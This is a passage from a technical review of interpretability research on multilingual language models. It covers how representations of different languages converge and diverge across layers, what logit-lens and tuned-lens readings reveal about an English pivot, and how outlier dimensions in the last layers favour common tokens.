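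In mBERT, the decline is gradual. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that CKA between English and Russian sentences rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 of 12 and then decreased. Other language pairs followed the same trend, both before and after fine-tuning. An earlier study by Singh and colleagues had found no alignment between languages at any layer of mBERT. Muller and colleagues pointed out that that study used a different kind of task, but they did not resolve the disagreement.

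They also tested whether the upper layers matter for cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns a task in one language and performs it in another. They replaced the pretrained weights of two layers with random ones, fine-tuned mBERT to analyse the grammar of English sentences, and tested it on other languages. Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered the score in the other languages by 15.8 points, from 53.2, but lowered it in English by only 1.0 point. Resetting layers 11 and 12 raised the score in the other languages by 1.0 point and lowered it in English by 0.1.

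Muller and colleagues concluded that the upper layers are language-agnostic, which fits poorly with their finding that the languages grow less similar there. Their experiment shows instead that fine-tuning can replace what those layers learned in pretraining. Because its tasks involve predicting grammatical labels, it doesn't show whether a model could produce words without its pretrained last layers.

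Similarity between languages can change differently across layers when the inputs are short phrases. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared descriptions of the same colours across languages in six decoders, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. CKA between languages was highest in the early layers and fell with depth.

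CKA may start high because it compares patterns of similarity within each language rather than comparing translations directly. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, and so do "verde oscuro" and "verde claro". The embeddings alone can give English and Spanish similar patterns, even if the model has not connected "green" with "verde". Full sentences rarely match so neatly, which leaves more room for similarity to rise in the early layers.

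### Which experts each language uses

In a mixture-of-experts model, most or all layers have many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, ran 1,300 Hebrew passages and their English translations through two such models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. They recorded how much each model used each of the 128 experts in every layer for each language, then computed the cosine between the two languages' usage values for each layer.

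Similarity between languages was lowest in the deepest layers of both Qwen3 and Nemotron. In Qwen3 it was also low in the earliest layers, which fits the familiar pattern of higher similarity in the middle layers. Averaged over all layers with experts, similarity was 0.724 in Qwen3 and 0.818 in Nemotron.

Bar Joseph and colleagues call this activation similarity, but it compares which experts are active, not the hidden states. The router chooses experts based on the hidden state, so a difference in routing implies some difference in the states. But a small change in the state can change which expert is chosen, and a large change may not. The lists also contain no negative numbers, so two different patterns of expert use can have a cosine well above zero. A value of 0.724 here is therefore not comparable to a cosine of 0.724 between hidden states.

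In the last layers, both models also concentrated Hebrew tokens on a few experts while spreading English tokens more evenly. Bar Joseph and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of Hebrew in pretraining. After they continued training both models on a mixture of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, Nemotron's average similarity rose from 0.818 to 0.957, and its average score on six Hebrew tasks rose from 65.6 to 68.0. A model can therefore handle Hebrew at least as well while sending Hebrew and English to nearly the same experts. Some of the late difference in routing may reflect scarce training data rather than a requirement for writing in another language.

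### Probes find the language at nearly every depth

One interpretation of the rise and fall in similarity is that the middle layers discard information about the input language and the last layers add back information about the output language. If the middle layers discarded information about the input language, probes should fail to identify it there.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese in six models. Using the hidden state at a sentence's final token, the probes' average accuracy was about 18% to 20% at the embeddings, roughly chance, and 93% or more after the first layer. They conclude that the languages become sharply separated in the first layer and that accuracy stays above 90% in all six models after that.

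Their table does not fully support the second conclusion. Average accuracy across layers was between 92.9% and 96.2% in five models but 85.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. In that model's last layer, the probe recognised only 59.2% of the Chinese sentences. The later version, *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), again emphasises the early jump, which it reports as 73.5 to 80.7 points depending on the model.

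The choice of token probably explains much of the jump's size. If most sentences end in the same punctuation mark or special token, its embedding doesn't indicate the language. The first attention layer can add information from the preceding words, which sharply raises accuracy. A probe that used all the words could probably have identified the language from the embeddings.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged over all tokens and found no such jump between the first layer and the rest. They trained a classifier on each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to identify about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences per language. They scored each classifier with F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned sentences and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average F1 was 0.91 at layer 1 and 0.88 at both the middle layer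 (8) and the last layer (16).

Script may help such a classifier a great deal. Thai, the only language in the data written in Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer. Hindi, which shares its script with several other languages in the data, scored between 0.74 and 0.77.

Martins and Dunn therefore also studied 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They placed an unambiguous Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence before each string and measured only the string's hidden states. The tokens were the same each time, but the preceding sentence shifted their hidden states relative to the averages for the three languages, so the language signal depends partly on context.

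The shifts were much smaller in the first and last layers. In the last layer, this may be because the state has to favour the next word of the string, which is the same whatever sentence came before.

### How translations can be similar while probes succeed

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of result can both be true. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a content vector, which is the same for a sentence and its translation, and a language vector, which is the same for every sentence in a language. The content vector has length 6, and the language vector has length 1 in a middle layer and 3 in a late layer. The English and Finnish language vectors point in opposite directions. Content vectors for different sentences are at right angles to each other and to the language vectors.

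| | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Language's share of the squared length | 3% | 20% |
| Cosine, same content in two languages | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Cosine, different content in one language | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Cosine, different content in two languages | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe for language | 100% | 100% |

For a translated pair in the middle layer, the content vectors contribute 36 to the dot product and the language vectors subtract 1. Each state has a squared length of 37, so the cosine is 35/37, or about 0.95. The probe uses only the direction of the language vector, so it succeeds at both depths. In a real model, it would fail only if sentences varied enough along that direction to obscure the difference between languages.

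In the table's late layers, translations become less similar and different sentences in the same language become more similar, as Shao and colleagues found. Unrelated sentences in two languages also become less similar, as Leino and Tiedemann found. Real hidden states also have a large component shared by all sentences, which raises every cosine similarity.

The model also explains why the measures disagree. CKA and PWCCA both subtract each language's average, which removes the language vector, so both would be 1 in the middle layer and in the late one. The English–Finnish models come close to this, since cosine falls sharply and PWCCA only slightly. In mBERT, CKA also declines, so a longer language vector cannot be the whole explanation, and the arrangement of sentences within each language must also change.

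Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, measured something like these two parts in XLM-R. For each of 88 languages, they computed the average hidden state and the directions in which states varied most around it. These directions were very similar across languages. In layers 6 to 11 of 12, the typical difference between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees. But the averages differed, along axes that stayed fairly stable through the middle layers. Languages grouped loosely by family along these axes, but more by script in the early layers and the last one, where the states are closest to actual tokens.

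Changing the language signal in a model can show whether the model uses it. In *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) calculated the difference between the average hidden states of English and another language, then added it to mBERT's hidden states for an English text. The model then predicted tokens in the other language, many of them word-by-word translations of the input. The translations were poor, but the experiment shows that this difference affects which language mBERT produces.

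Martins and Dunn reach a similar view of Llama 3.2 1B. Groups of Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences overlapped more at layer 8 than at layer 16, but at each of layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the average of their own language. Martins and Dunn suggest describing layers by how strongly they express language rather than by whether they contain it.

### Comparing models instead of languages

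Researchers can also give the same text to two models with different training to see which layers change when a model learns a language. This doesn't measure late language divergence, which requires comparing translations in a single model.

In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to translate between English and four Indian languages. They used CKA to compare each copy with the original model on the same translation examples, computing it separately for the source sentences and their translations. The table gives their results for Bengali in the last three of the model's 36 layers.

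| Fine-tuned for | Text compared | Layer 34 | Layer 35 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali to English | Bengali source | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Bengali to English | English translation | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| English to Bengali | English source | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| English to Bengali | Bengali translation | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

The fall from 0.64 to 0.43 for the Bengali source is little evidence of a change in translation. After the last layer, a state at a source position affects only the prediction of the next source token, because no attention layer follows. Fine-tuning for translation usually leaves those predictions out of the loss, so the states can change without affecting the output.

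For the translations, similarity to the original model at layer 36 was 0.82 when the output was English but 0.29 when it was Bengali. The contrast was similar for the other three languages. The last layer therefore changed most when the model learned to write an Indian language.

The original model's weakness in translating from English to Bengali may explain part of the contrast, because fine-tuning had more to change in that direction. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was only 1.8 from English to Bengali, compared with 15.0 from Bengali to English. The final normalisation may also exaggerate the drop at layer 36 if Gain and colleagues took their states from the Transformers library, but it is less likely to explain the large difference between the two directions at that layer.

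A pretraining experiment found the largest changes elsewhere. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters and 12 layers, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. All the models shared the same architecture, tokeniser, training recipe and source of English text. Separate comparisons matched either the amount of English or the total amount of training.

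Two models can arrange the same concepts identically but use different coordinates, so Mukherjee and colleagues rotated one model's states at each layer to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They then located 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" falls on a line from white to red. They measured the difference between the two models and subtracted the average difference between English-only models trained with different random seeds.

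The remaining difference was positive in all 32 comparisons, so learning a second language changed how the models arranged English concepts more than chance variation between training runs did. On average, the difference rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and shrank in the final layers, though it stayed above its level at the input. The middle peak remained after removing differences in vector length. But the researchers trained each bilingual condition with only one seed, chose the contrasts by hand and did not test the models' output.

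This result is evidence against any account in which the middle layers are neutral and languages matter only at the end. A second language had its largest effect on English in the middle layers, where translations usually look most alike, so a representation that several languages use can still depend on which languages those are.

The difference may be smaller in the last layers because both models in each comparison read English and had to predict English words, so training pushed their final states towards similar forms. In Gain and colleagues' experiment, the last layer changed much less for English output than for output in an Indian language. Both results would make sense if the last layers depend mainly on the language of the next word, while the middle layers reflect all the languages in the training text.

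## Reading words out of the middle layers

The logit lens turns the hidden state after any layer into word probabilities, showing which words that state would lead to. Similarity scores and probes measure only how much hidden states depend on language. In the lens's best-known multilingual result, some of Llama-2's intermediate states decode to the English word while the model is translating a French word into Chinese. Researchers disagree about whether this means the model is working in English, partly because of the tools they use.

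### From "fleur" to "花"

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 prompts that listed four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" and "雪" (snow). Each prompt ended with a fifth French word and an opening quotation mark where its translation should begin. When the fifth word was "fleur" (flower), the correct next token was "花".

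Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to the hidden state at that quotation mark after every layer, which gave a probability for each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the middle layers decoded to "flower" and the final layer to "花".

Which of the two words scores higher depends on a single direction:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{flower})}{P(\text{花})} = (u_{\text{flower}} - u_{\text{花}})\cdot \tilde h$$

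Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised state and each $u$ is a word's row in the unembedding.

Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. About 90% of Llama-2's training text is English and 0.13% is Chinese, though that still comes to 2.6 billion Chinese tokens. The models had to translate a word, repeat a word, and fill in the missing word in a sentence describing it. The Chinese tests used 139 words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. The German, French and Russian tests used fewer words.

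When the models translated into Chinese or filled gaps in Chinese sentences, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's and rose steeply over the last five layers. The largest model went through three phases when translating.

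| Layers of Llama-2-70B | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

An uncertainty of 14 bits is equivalent to a random choice among about 16,000 tokens, and one of 1–2 bits to a choice among two to four. Token energy measures how well a state lines up with the vocabulary as a whole:

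$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average over } t \text{ of } \cos^2(u_t, h)}{\text{average over } s, t \text{ of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

A state with an energy of 100% would align with the vocabulary's rows as closely as those rows typically align with each other. At 20%, most of the state lies in directions that barely affect any word's score.

In this model, Chinese overtakes English about ten layers before the end, whereas the adjacent-layer jump usually occurs in the last layer or two. Wendler and colleagues did not measure the angle between adjacent layers, but the difference in depth suggests that the vocabulary switch and the jump are separate events.

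### English words or English-leaning concepts

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent a concept, together with information about the context and the target language. The concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to "花" because the model was trained on much more English. The last layers then turn the concept into a word of the target language and discard whatever no longer matters for the next token. On this account, English is a pivot only in the sense that the concepts are biased towards it, and the model never produces an English word to translate. Wendler and colleagues consider the popular explanation, that such a model works in English and translates at the last moment, too simple, mainly because token energy is so low in the layers where English is the most probable language.

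The low token energy shows that a middle-layer state contains much more than an English word. But the later layers may still use the part that points towards "flower", so a more literal pivot remains possible. Wendler and colleagues claim only that their account is consistent with the measurements.

The repetition task complicates both explanations. A model could repeat a word without understanding it, yet for German, French and Russian words the probability of English still rose first, though less strongly than in the other tasks. For Chinese words, the probabilities of English and Chinese rose at about the same time. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation explains the difference, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

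Their own results for Estonian don't fit this explanation. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, but Estonian still overtook English in the intermediate layers of Llama-2-7B on the repetition task, much as Chinese did. Llama-2 may be so weak in Estonian that it copies the pieces of a word without processing the word's meaning.

### Models trained on other mixtures

If English leads because it dominates the training text, a different mixture should put a different language in the middle layers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* by comparing Llama-2 with models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. For each language, they chose one model built from an English-centred model's weights and one trained from scratch on English and that language together. The contrast was clearest for Japanese.

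| Model | English in training text | Japanese in training text | Words decoded from middle layers on Japanese gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow | 10% | 90% | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% | 48.6% | mainly Japanese |

Swallow's percentages cover only its continued training, which began from Llama-2. English words remained readable in its middle layers even though most of the text in this later training was Japanese. LLM-jp-3 was trained on similar amounts of both languages from the start, and English appeared much less in its middle layers. The order in which a model is trained on its languages may therefore matter as well as their proportions. But the two models also differ in other ways, and Zhong and colleagues did not train a pair that differed only in order.

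The middle layers can decode to a word from a language other than the two in the prompt. When the models translated French "préparation" into Chinese, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to "prepar", the start of an English word. LLM-jp-3's decoded to the Japanese "準備" before its final layers produced the Chinese "准备". Swallow's decoded to a mixture of "prepar" and "準備". In models trained from scratch on two languages, probability often moved from a language resembling the source to one resembling the target, and then to the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this a "probabilistic cascade".

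They also asked 49 questions about "our country", such as what its highest mountain is. When the question was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers mostly favoured the answer for the United States, while the Japanese-specialised models favoured the answer for Japan from earlier on. However, because the American answers were in English and the Japanese answers in Japanese, the measurement can't separate a bias towards American facts from the usual tendency to favour English words.

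Aya-23-8B, a Cohere model trained on a balanced mixture of languages and tuned to follow instructions in 23 of them, is an intermediate case. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Llama-3.1-8B, whose training tokens were only about 8% multilingual. When translating from English into Chinese, Llama decoded to English until the final layers. In layers 20 to 27, Aya gave noticeable probability to several languages, including Japanese, but English was still the strongest.

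Across 54 translation tasks, Trinley and colleagues found that the two models' probability curves differed significantly for eight of 13 languages, although they list only seven. They also cite an earlier study by Schut, Gal and Farquhar, in which English was active about 50% of the time in Aya-23 and 70% in Gemma-2-27B. Balanced training seems to reduce English's lead but not eliminate it.

Trinley and colleagues' English-to-Chinese example is weaker evidence for a pivot than Wendler and colleagues' prompts, which contained no English. Its prompt already contains the English word, so a high probability for that word could come from the input. The Japanese signal is also uncertain because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, and Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap probably remains in their word lists.

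A change in training text often comes with a change of tokeniser. Trinley and colleagues' third model, Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, decoded to Chinese through most of its layers even when translating from English. Its developers had trained it on large amounts of Chinese text and added 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary, and either change could make Chinese words easier to decode. Separating the two effects would require models that share a tokeniser and differ only in their training text.

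### Different answers from the same hidden state

All these comparisons rely on the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues checked how far the results depend on it by comparing it with the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The Gaussian mixture does not use the vocabulary and classifies a state by its position among other states.

To build the mixture, they ran up to 100 prompts per language through a model and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each language's states at each layer. The probability that a new state $h$ belongs to language $\ell$ is then

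$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the average state for that language, $\Sigma_\ell$ describes the spread around it, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $h$. A state near the French average and far from the others gets a high probability of being French, whatever word it decodes to.

For the main comparison, Bayazit and colleagues examined states from the middle of exam questions in ten languages other than English. They used the two lenses to generate short continuations from each layer, and a separate program identified the language. The logit lens gave much more probability to English than the mixture did, especially between half and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The tuned lens and the mixture both favoured the language of the question. The gap in English probability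 was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B. In Apertus-8B, from the most multilingual family they tested, the two lenses and the mixture all gave English little probability.

The invented model with the words "cat" and "chat" shows how the methods can give different results even when they all work correctly. This version leaves out the unrelated third coordinate. As before, the score for "chat" is the first coordinate (meaning) plus the second (language), and the score for "cat" is the first minus the second. In a middle layer, the average state is (2, −1) for French texts and (2, −3) for English ones. In the last layer, it is (2, 1) for French texts and (2, −1) for English ones.

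| Middle-layer state | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text, (2, −1) | "cat", by 3 to 1 | "chat", by 3 to 1 | French |
| English text, (2, −3) | "cat", by 5 to −1 | "cat", by 3 to 1 | English |

The logit lens scores both states unchanged, and English gets the higher score for each. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final scores, so it adds 2 to the second coordinate. The mixture assigns each state to the language with the nearest average. For the French text, all three results correctly describe the state, but only the logit lens result suggests that the model is working in English.

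The mixture is biased towards identifying the input language, because Bayazit and colleagues fitted it to states grouped by that language. It can also have low confidence about a state from which a trained probe could still recover the language, because it is fitted to describe where each language's states lie, not to find the direction that best separates them. In Apertus-8B, the mixture's confidence stayed low until it rose in the late layers. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, it fell near the start and recovered through the middle and later layers. In OLMo-2, a mainly English model, it was high almost throughout. The late rise in Apertus is consistent with late language divergence, since states from different languages would become easier to tell apart as the languages separate.

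Logit-lens continuations may exaggerate English's lead. The language-identification step assigns every continuation, even garbled text, to one of the candidate languages. If the fragments in garbled text look more like English than the other candidates, a failure to decode would count as evidence for an English pivot.

Bayazit and colleagues' results changed little with the subject of the exam questions. Instruction tuning also made little difference, although the researchers had expected it to increase English's lead. The choice of model and method mattered far more.

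They then used the mixture and the logit lens to follow OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B through ten checkpoints each, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. Most of the change occurred in the last quarter of the layers. In OLMo-2, the mixture already gave confident results at the first checkpoint, while the logit lens results settled over the first 20% to 30% of the period. In Apertus, both changed sharply between roughly 20% and 40% of the way through, after which the leading language in the late layers had an average probability of about 0.9.

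This change in Apertus spans only two or three checkpoints, which are about 420 billion tokens apart, so a gradual change over several hundred billion tokens could look equally sharp. The two methods seldom chose the same language in either model, and agreed least in Apertus. This was true at every stage of training, so undertraining doesn't explain their disagreement. Bayazit and colleagues stress that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so their comparison can't determine which method is right.

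### How a lens can make the switch look late

The unembedding may not fit middle-layer states, because training never applies it to them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM, a multilingual model, and for GPT-Neo. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the logit lens did not. With the logit lens alone, meaningful words would seem to emerge late in such a model, whatever the earlier layers compute.

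Even when both lenses show the same process, the logit lens can show it much later. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst". The relevant steps were visible from layer 3 with the tuned lens, but only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens.

The two-word model shows how the same problem could produce a late switch between languages. Between the middle layer and the last, the second coordinate rises by 2 for both French and English texts. This changes the word decoded from the French text from "cat" to "chat", but the French and English states are as far apart as before. The later layers have moved all the states to where the unembedding can use them, without adding any information about which language to write.

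The tuned lens has the opposite bias, because researchers train it to reproduce the model's final prediction. If a state representing the English word "flower" reliably leads to "花", training pushes the lens to decode that state as "花". Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it could hide the detour through English they were looking for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that the tuned lens is better at showing what a model will probably predict than what it is computing.

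*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer method that avoids training towards the final answer. It replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect on the model's current and later outputs, calculated over 1,000 prompts. It agrees closely with the logit lens in the last several layers and finds readable words at depths where the logit lens does not. It could be a useful third check on the "fleur" result, but the choice of prompts would matter. If they were mostly English, the average effect of a concept would be to make English words more likely, so the lens would favour English whether or not the model used it as a pivot.

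It can also be hard to tell which language a token belongs to. For words that Llama-2 can split in several ways, Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. For "flower", these tokens include "f" and "fl", which could also begin "fleur". This probably had little effect on their results, since they found almost no probability on words of the input language. For "花", the tokens include the first of the character's three bytes, which it shares with about 4,000 other characters, many of them also used in Japanese. Similarly, the "prepar" that Zhong and colleagues decoded from Llama-2 could begin Spanish "preparación" as well as English "preparation".

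Zhong and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by scoring whole words. They multiplied the probabilities of a word's tokens, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time. But this gives lower scores to words with more tokens. A one-token English word with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6, while a two-token Arabic word whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 scores only 0.36. Since languages that are rare in the training text usually need more tokens per word, their words can appear to emerge later for this reason alone. *LinguaMap* instead reassembles the decoded pieces into whole words before identifying their language. This helps with shared fragments but works only if the lens produces readable text.

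### What a vocabulary switch establishes

If Llama-2-70B stopped at layer 60 and used its own unembedding, it would usually write the English word, such as "flower" instead of "花", and the translation would fail. The vocabulary switch therefore shows that the remaining layers must move the state along the direction that separates the two words.

The switch to the output language marks the depth at which the unembedding can use information about that language. The information may be in the state well before then, so the switch doesn't show that the model selects the language in the layers where it occurs. The tuned lens applies the same correction to every prompt, so it can't supply the language of a particular prompt by itself. When it recovers the right language from a layer where the logit lens decodes to English, the information must already be in the state.

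The switch may not be specific to languages. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied an English sentence while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the middle layers decoded to "orange", but the final layers decoded to "edly", the rest of the word. This is also a late change from a concept to the next token, but within a single language. The change from "flower" to "花" could be another example, in which the concept happens to have an English name.

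Interventions can test whether the model uses the English-leaning part of the state. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied states between prompts in three models and found that an English signal takes effect first, the content one layer later and the specific target language later still. The order that the logit lens suggests is therefore probably not just a decoding artefact. A more direct test would be to remove, from the middle layers only, the direction that separates "flower" from "花". If the model still translated correctly, the lean towards English would be a by-product of training. If the translation failed, and removing a random direction of the same size did not affect it, the later layers would depend on that lean, and a literal pivot through English would become much more plausible.

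## What the last layers add: evidence on the causes

Some of the late change in a multilingual model must come from something other than language, because the jump between adjacent layers also appears in models trained almost entirely on English. Four kinds of cause are possible, and several may operate in the same model.

### Four candidate causes

The last layers may prepare the hidden state for next-token prediction. In a middle layer, a state holds information that later positions can use through attention, but after the last layer it is used only to predict the next token. If this preparation causes the sharp changes, the direction of a late state should depend mainly on the token the model is about to predict, and changing that direction should change the token. Both should be true even in a model trained on one language.

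The last layers may also add a constant preference for common words, since "the" is a reasonable guess in English when there is no better clue in the context. If so, they should add nearly the same vector to most states, and removing that vector should make common words rarer in the output. Adding the same vector to the states of every language would usually make them more similar, so this preference can cause late language divergence only if it differs by language.

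A multilingual model may use its last layers to convert shared content into the words of one language. Those layers should then have components that are active for only one language, and replacing one language's components with another's should change the output language.

Three features of the architecture may also encourage or exaggerate late changes: the growing norm of the residual stream, the final normalisation, and whether the input embeddings and unembedding share a matrix. Their effects should appear whatever the training text, and should change when researchers change the design.

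### A few coordinates that favour common words

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues ran 50,000 English Wikipedia passages through eight models. Given 100 words, each model predicted the first token of the next word. They called a coordinate of the last hidden state an outlier dimension if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. They found 4 to 38 outlier dimensions per model, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. Most of these outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers.

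They then set the outlier dimensions to zero and repeated the predictions.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
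| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. However, this control does not match the size of the values removed, and removing very large values could do damage whatever their function. The variety of predicted tokens is better evidence that the outlier dimensions favor common words. Removing these dimensions made predictions more varied in five of the six models that lost much accuracy. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

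The unembedding explains how so few coordinates can do this. The score of a token $t$ is a sum over coordinates, which can be split into the outlier dimensions $O$ and the rest:

$$z_t = \sum_{i \in O} u_{t,i}\,\tilde h_i + \sum_{i \notin O} u_{t,i}\,\tilde h_i$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised last state and $u_t$ is the token's row in the unembedding. The outlier coordinates of $\tilde h$ have large values for most texts, so the first sum for a given token is roughly the same across most texts. The sum is high for common words because their rows have entries of unusually large magnitude in those coordinates, with signs that match those of $\tilde h$.

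In Pythia, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its weight in the softmax by about 150. They do so even when the model correctly predicts "States", because the other 5,084 dimensions raise the score of "States" above that of "the". Macocco and colleagues conclude that the preference for "the" is always present and that the model uses the rest of the state to override it.

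StableLM-12B doesn't fit this account, since its predictions became far less varied without its outlier dimensions. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancel out, so removing them has little effect.

To find where the large values come from, Macocco and colleagues looked for unusually large entries in the last MLP's output matrix and in the final normalisation. In Pythia, both sets of entries coincided with outlier dimensions far more often than expected by chance. The final normalisation affects only states that have passed through it, so the outliers must have been measured after it, and some that seem to appear in the last layer may come from the normalisation. In Llama-3-8B, only the large entries in the MLP matrix showed this overlap, which makes it more likely that the last layer itself adds the large values.

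Pythia's training history suggests that outlier dimensions are not the main source of its jump. Pythia-12B already had 38 of them after 4,000 training steps, and by 16,000 steps removing them lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Yet Shibata and colleagues found that the model's jump rate was still only about a tenth of its final value after some 30,000 steps. The accuracy loss from removing the outlier dimensions also kept growing, to 8.7 points, so they may still contribute to the jump's later growth. Deleting them from the states before and after the last layer would test this directly by showing how much of the turn disappears.

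All the test passages were in English, where a constant advantage for "the" helps. In Hindi text, the model would have to override that advantage at every word. For a multilingual test, researchers would need passages with the same content in several languages, and would have to identify outlier dimensions and count word frequencies separately for each language. They would then remove those dimensions, record both the accuracy and the language of the predicted tokens, and compare the results with those from removing a random component of equal size. If the same dimensions favour English words in every language, removing them should reduce stray English in Hindi output. If each language has its own outlier dimensions, the preference for common words could be part of how the model selects a language.

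### Outlier dimensions in multilingual encoders

Researchers have measured outlier dimensions in several languages, though the models were encoders. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, averaged hidden states over each sentence in XLM-R and mBERT. In XLM-R's last layer, unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.89 of it. The average was above 0.99 in each of the six languages they compared at this layer. Even if languages diverge in XLM-R's last layers, cosine similarity on the raw states would therefore hardly show it.

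Coordinate 588 is already an outlier in layer 8 of 12, so the last layer doesn't create the outlier. But the coordinate's average is −15.2 in layer 8 and +17.9 in the last layer. If both signs are right, the change in this coordinate alone turns the whole state by more than 130 degrees somewhere in the last four layers. This calculation is rough because the two averages come from different texts. Since the largest outliers occur in all or most of the languages tested, the turn would have little to do with choosing a language.

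The evidence on mBERT is mixed. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) found no major outlier dimensions in mBERT's last layer. Hämmerl and colleagues did find some, using the case-sensitive version of mBERT and averaging over sentences instead of looking at single words. But the largest contributed only 0.03 to an average similarity of 0.61.

Rajaee and Pilehvar saw English, Spanish and Arabic words of similar frequency group together in mBERT's last layer, which has no outlier dimensions. Word frequency can therefore shape late states in several languages without them. This grouping alone doesn't show whether frequency affects the output. Macocco and colleagues cite an earlier study by Puccetti and colleagues in which removing extreme dimensions from BERT seemed to make it predict common words more often. In decoders, removing them has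 the opposite effect.

### From context to the predicted token

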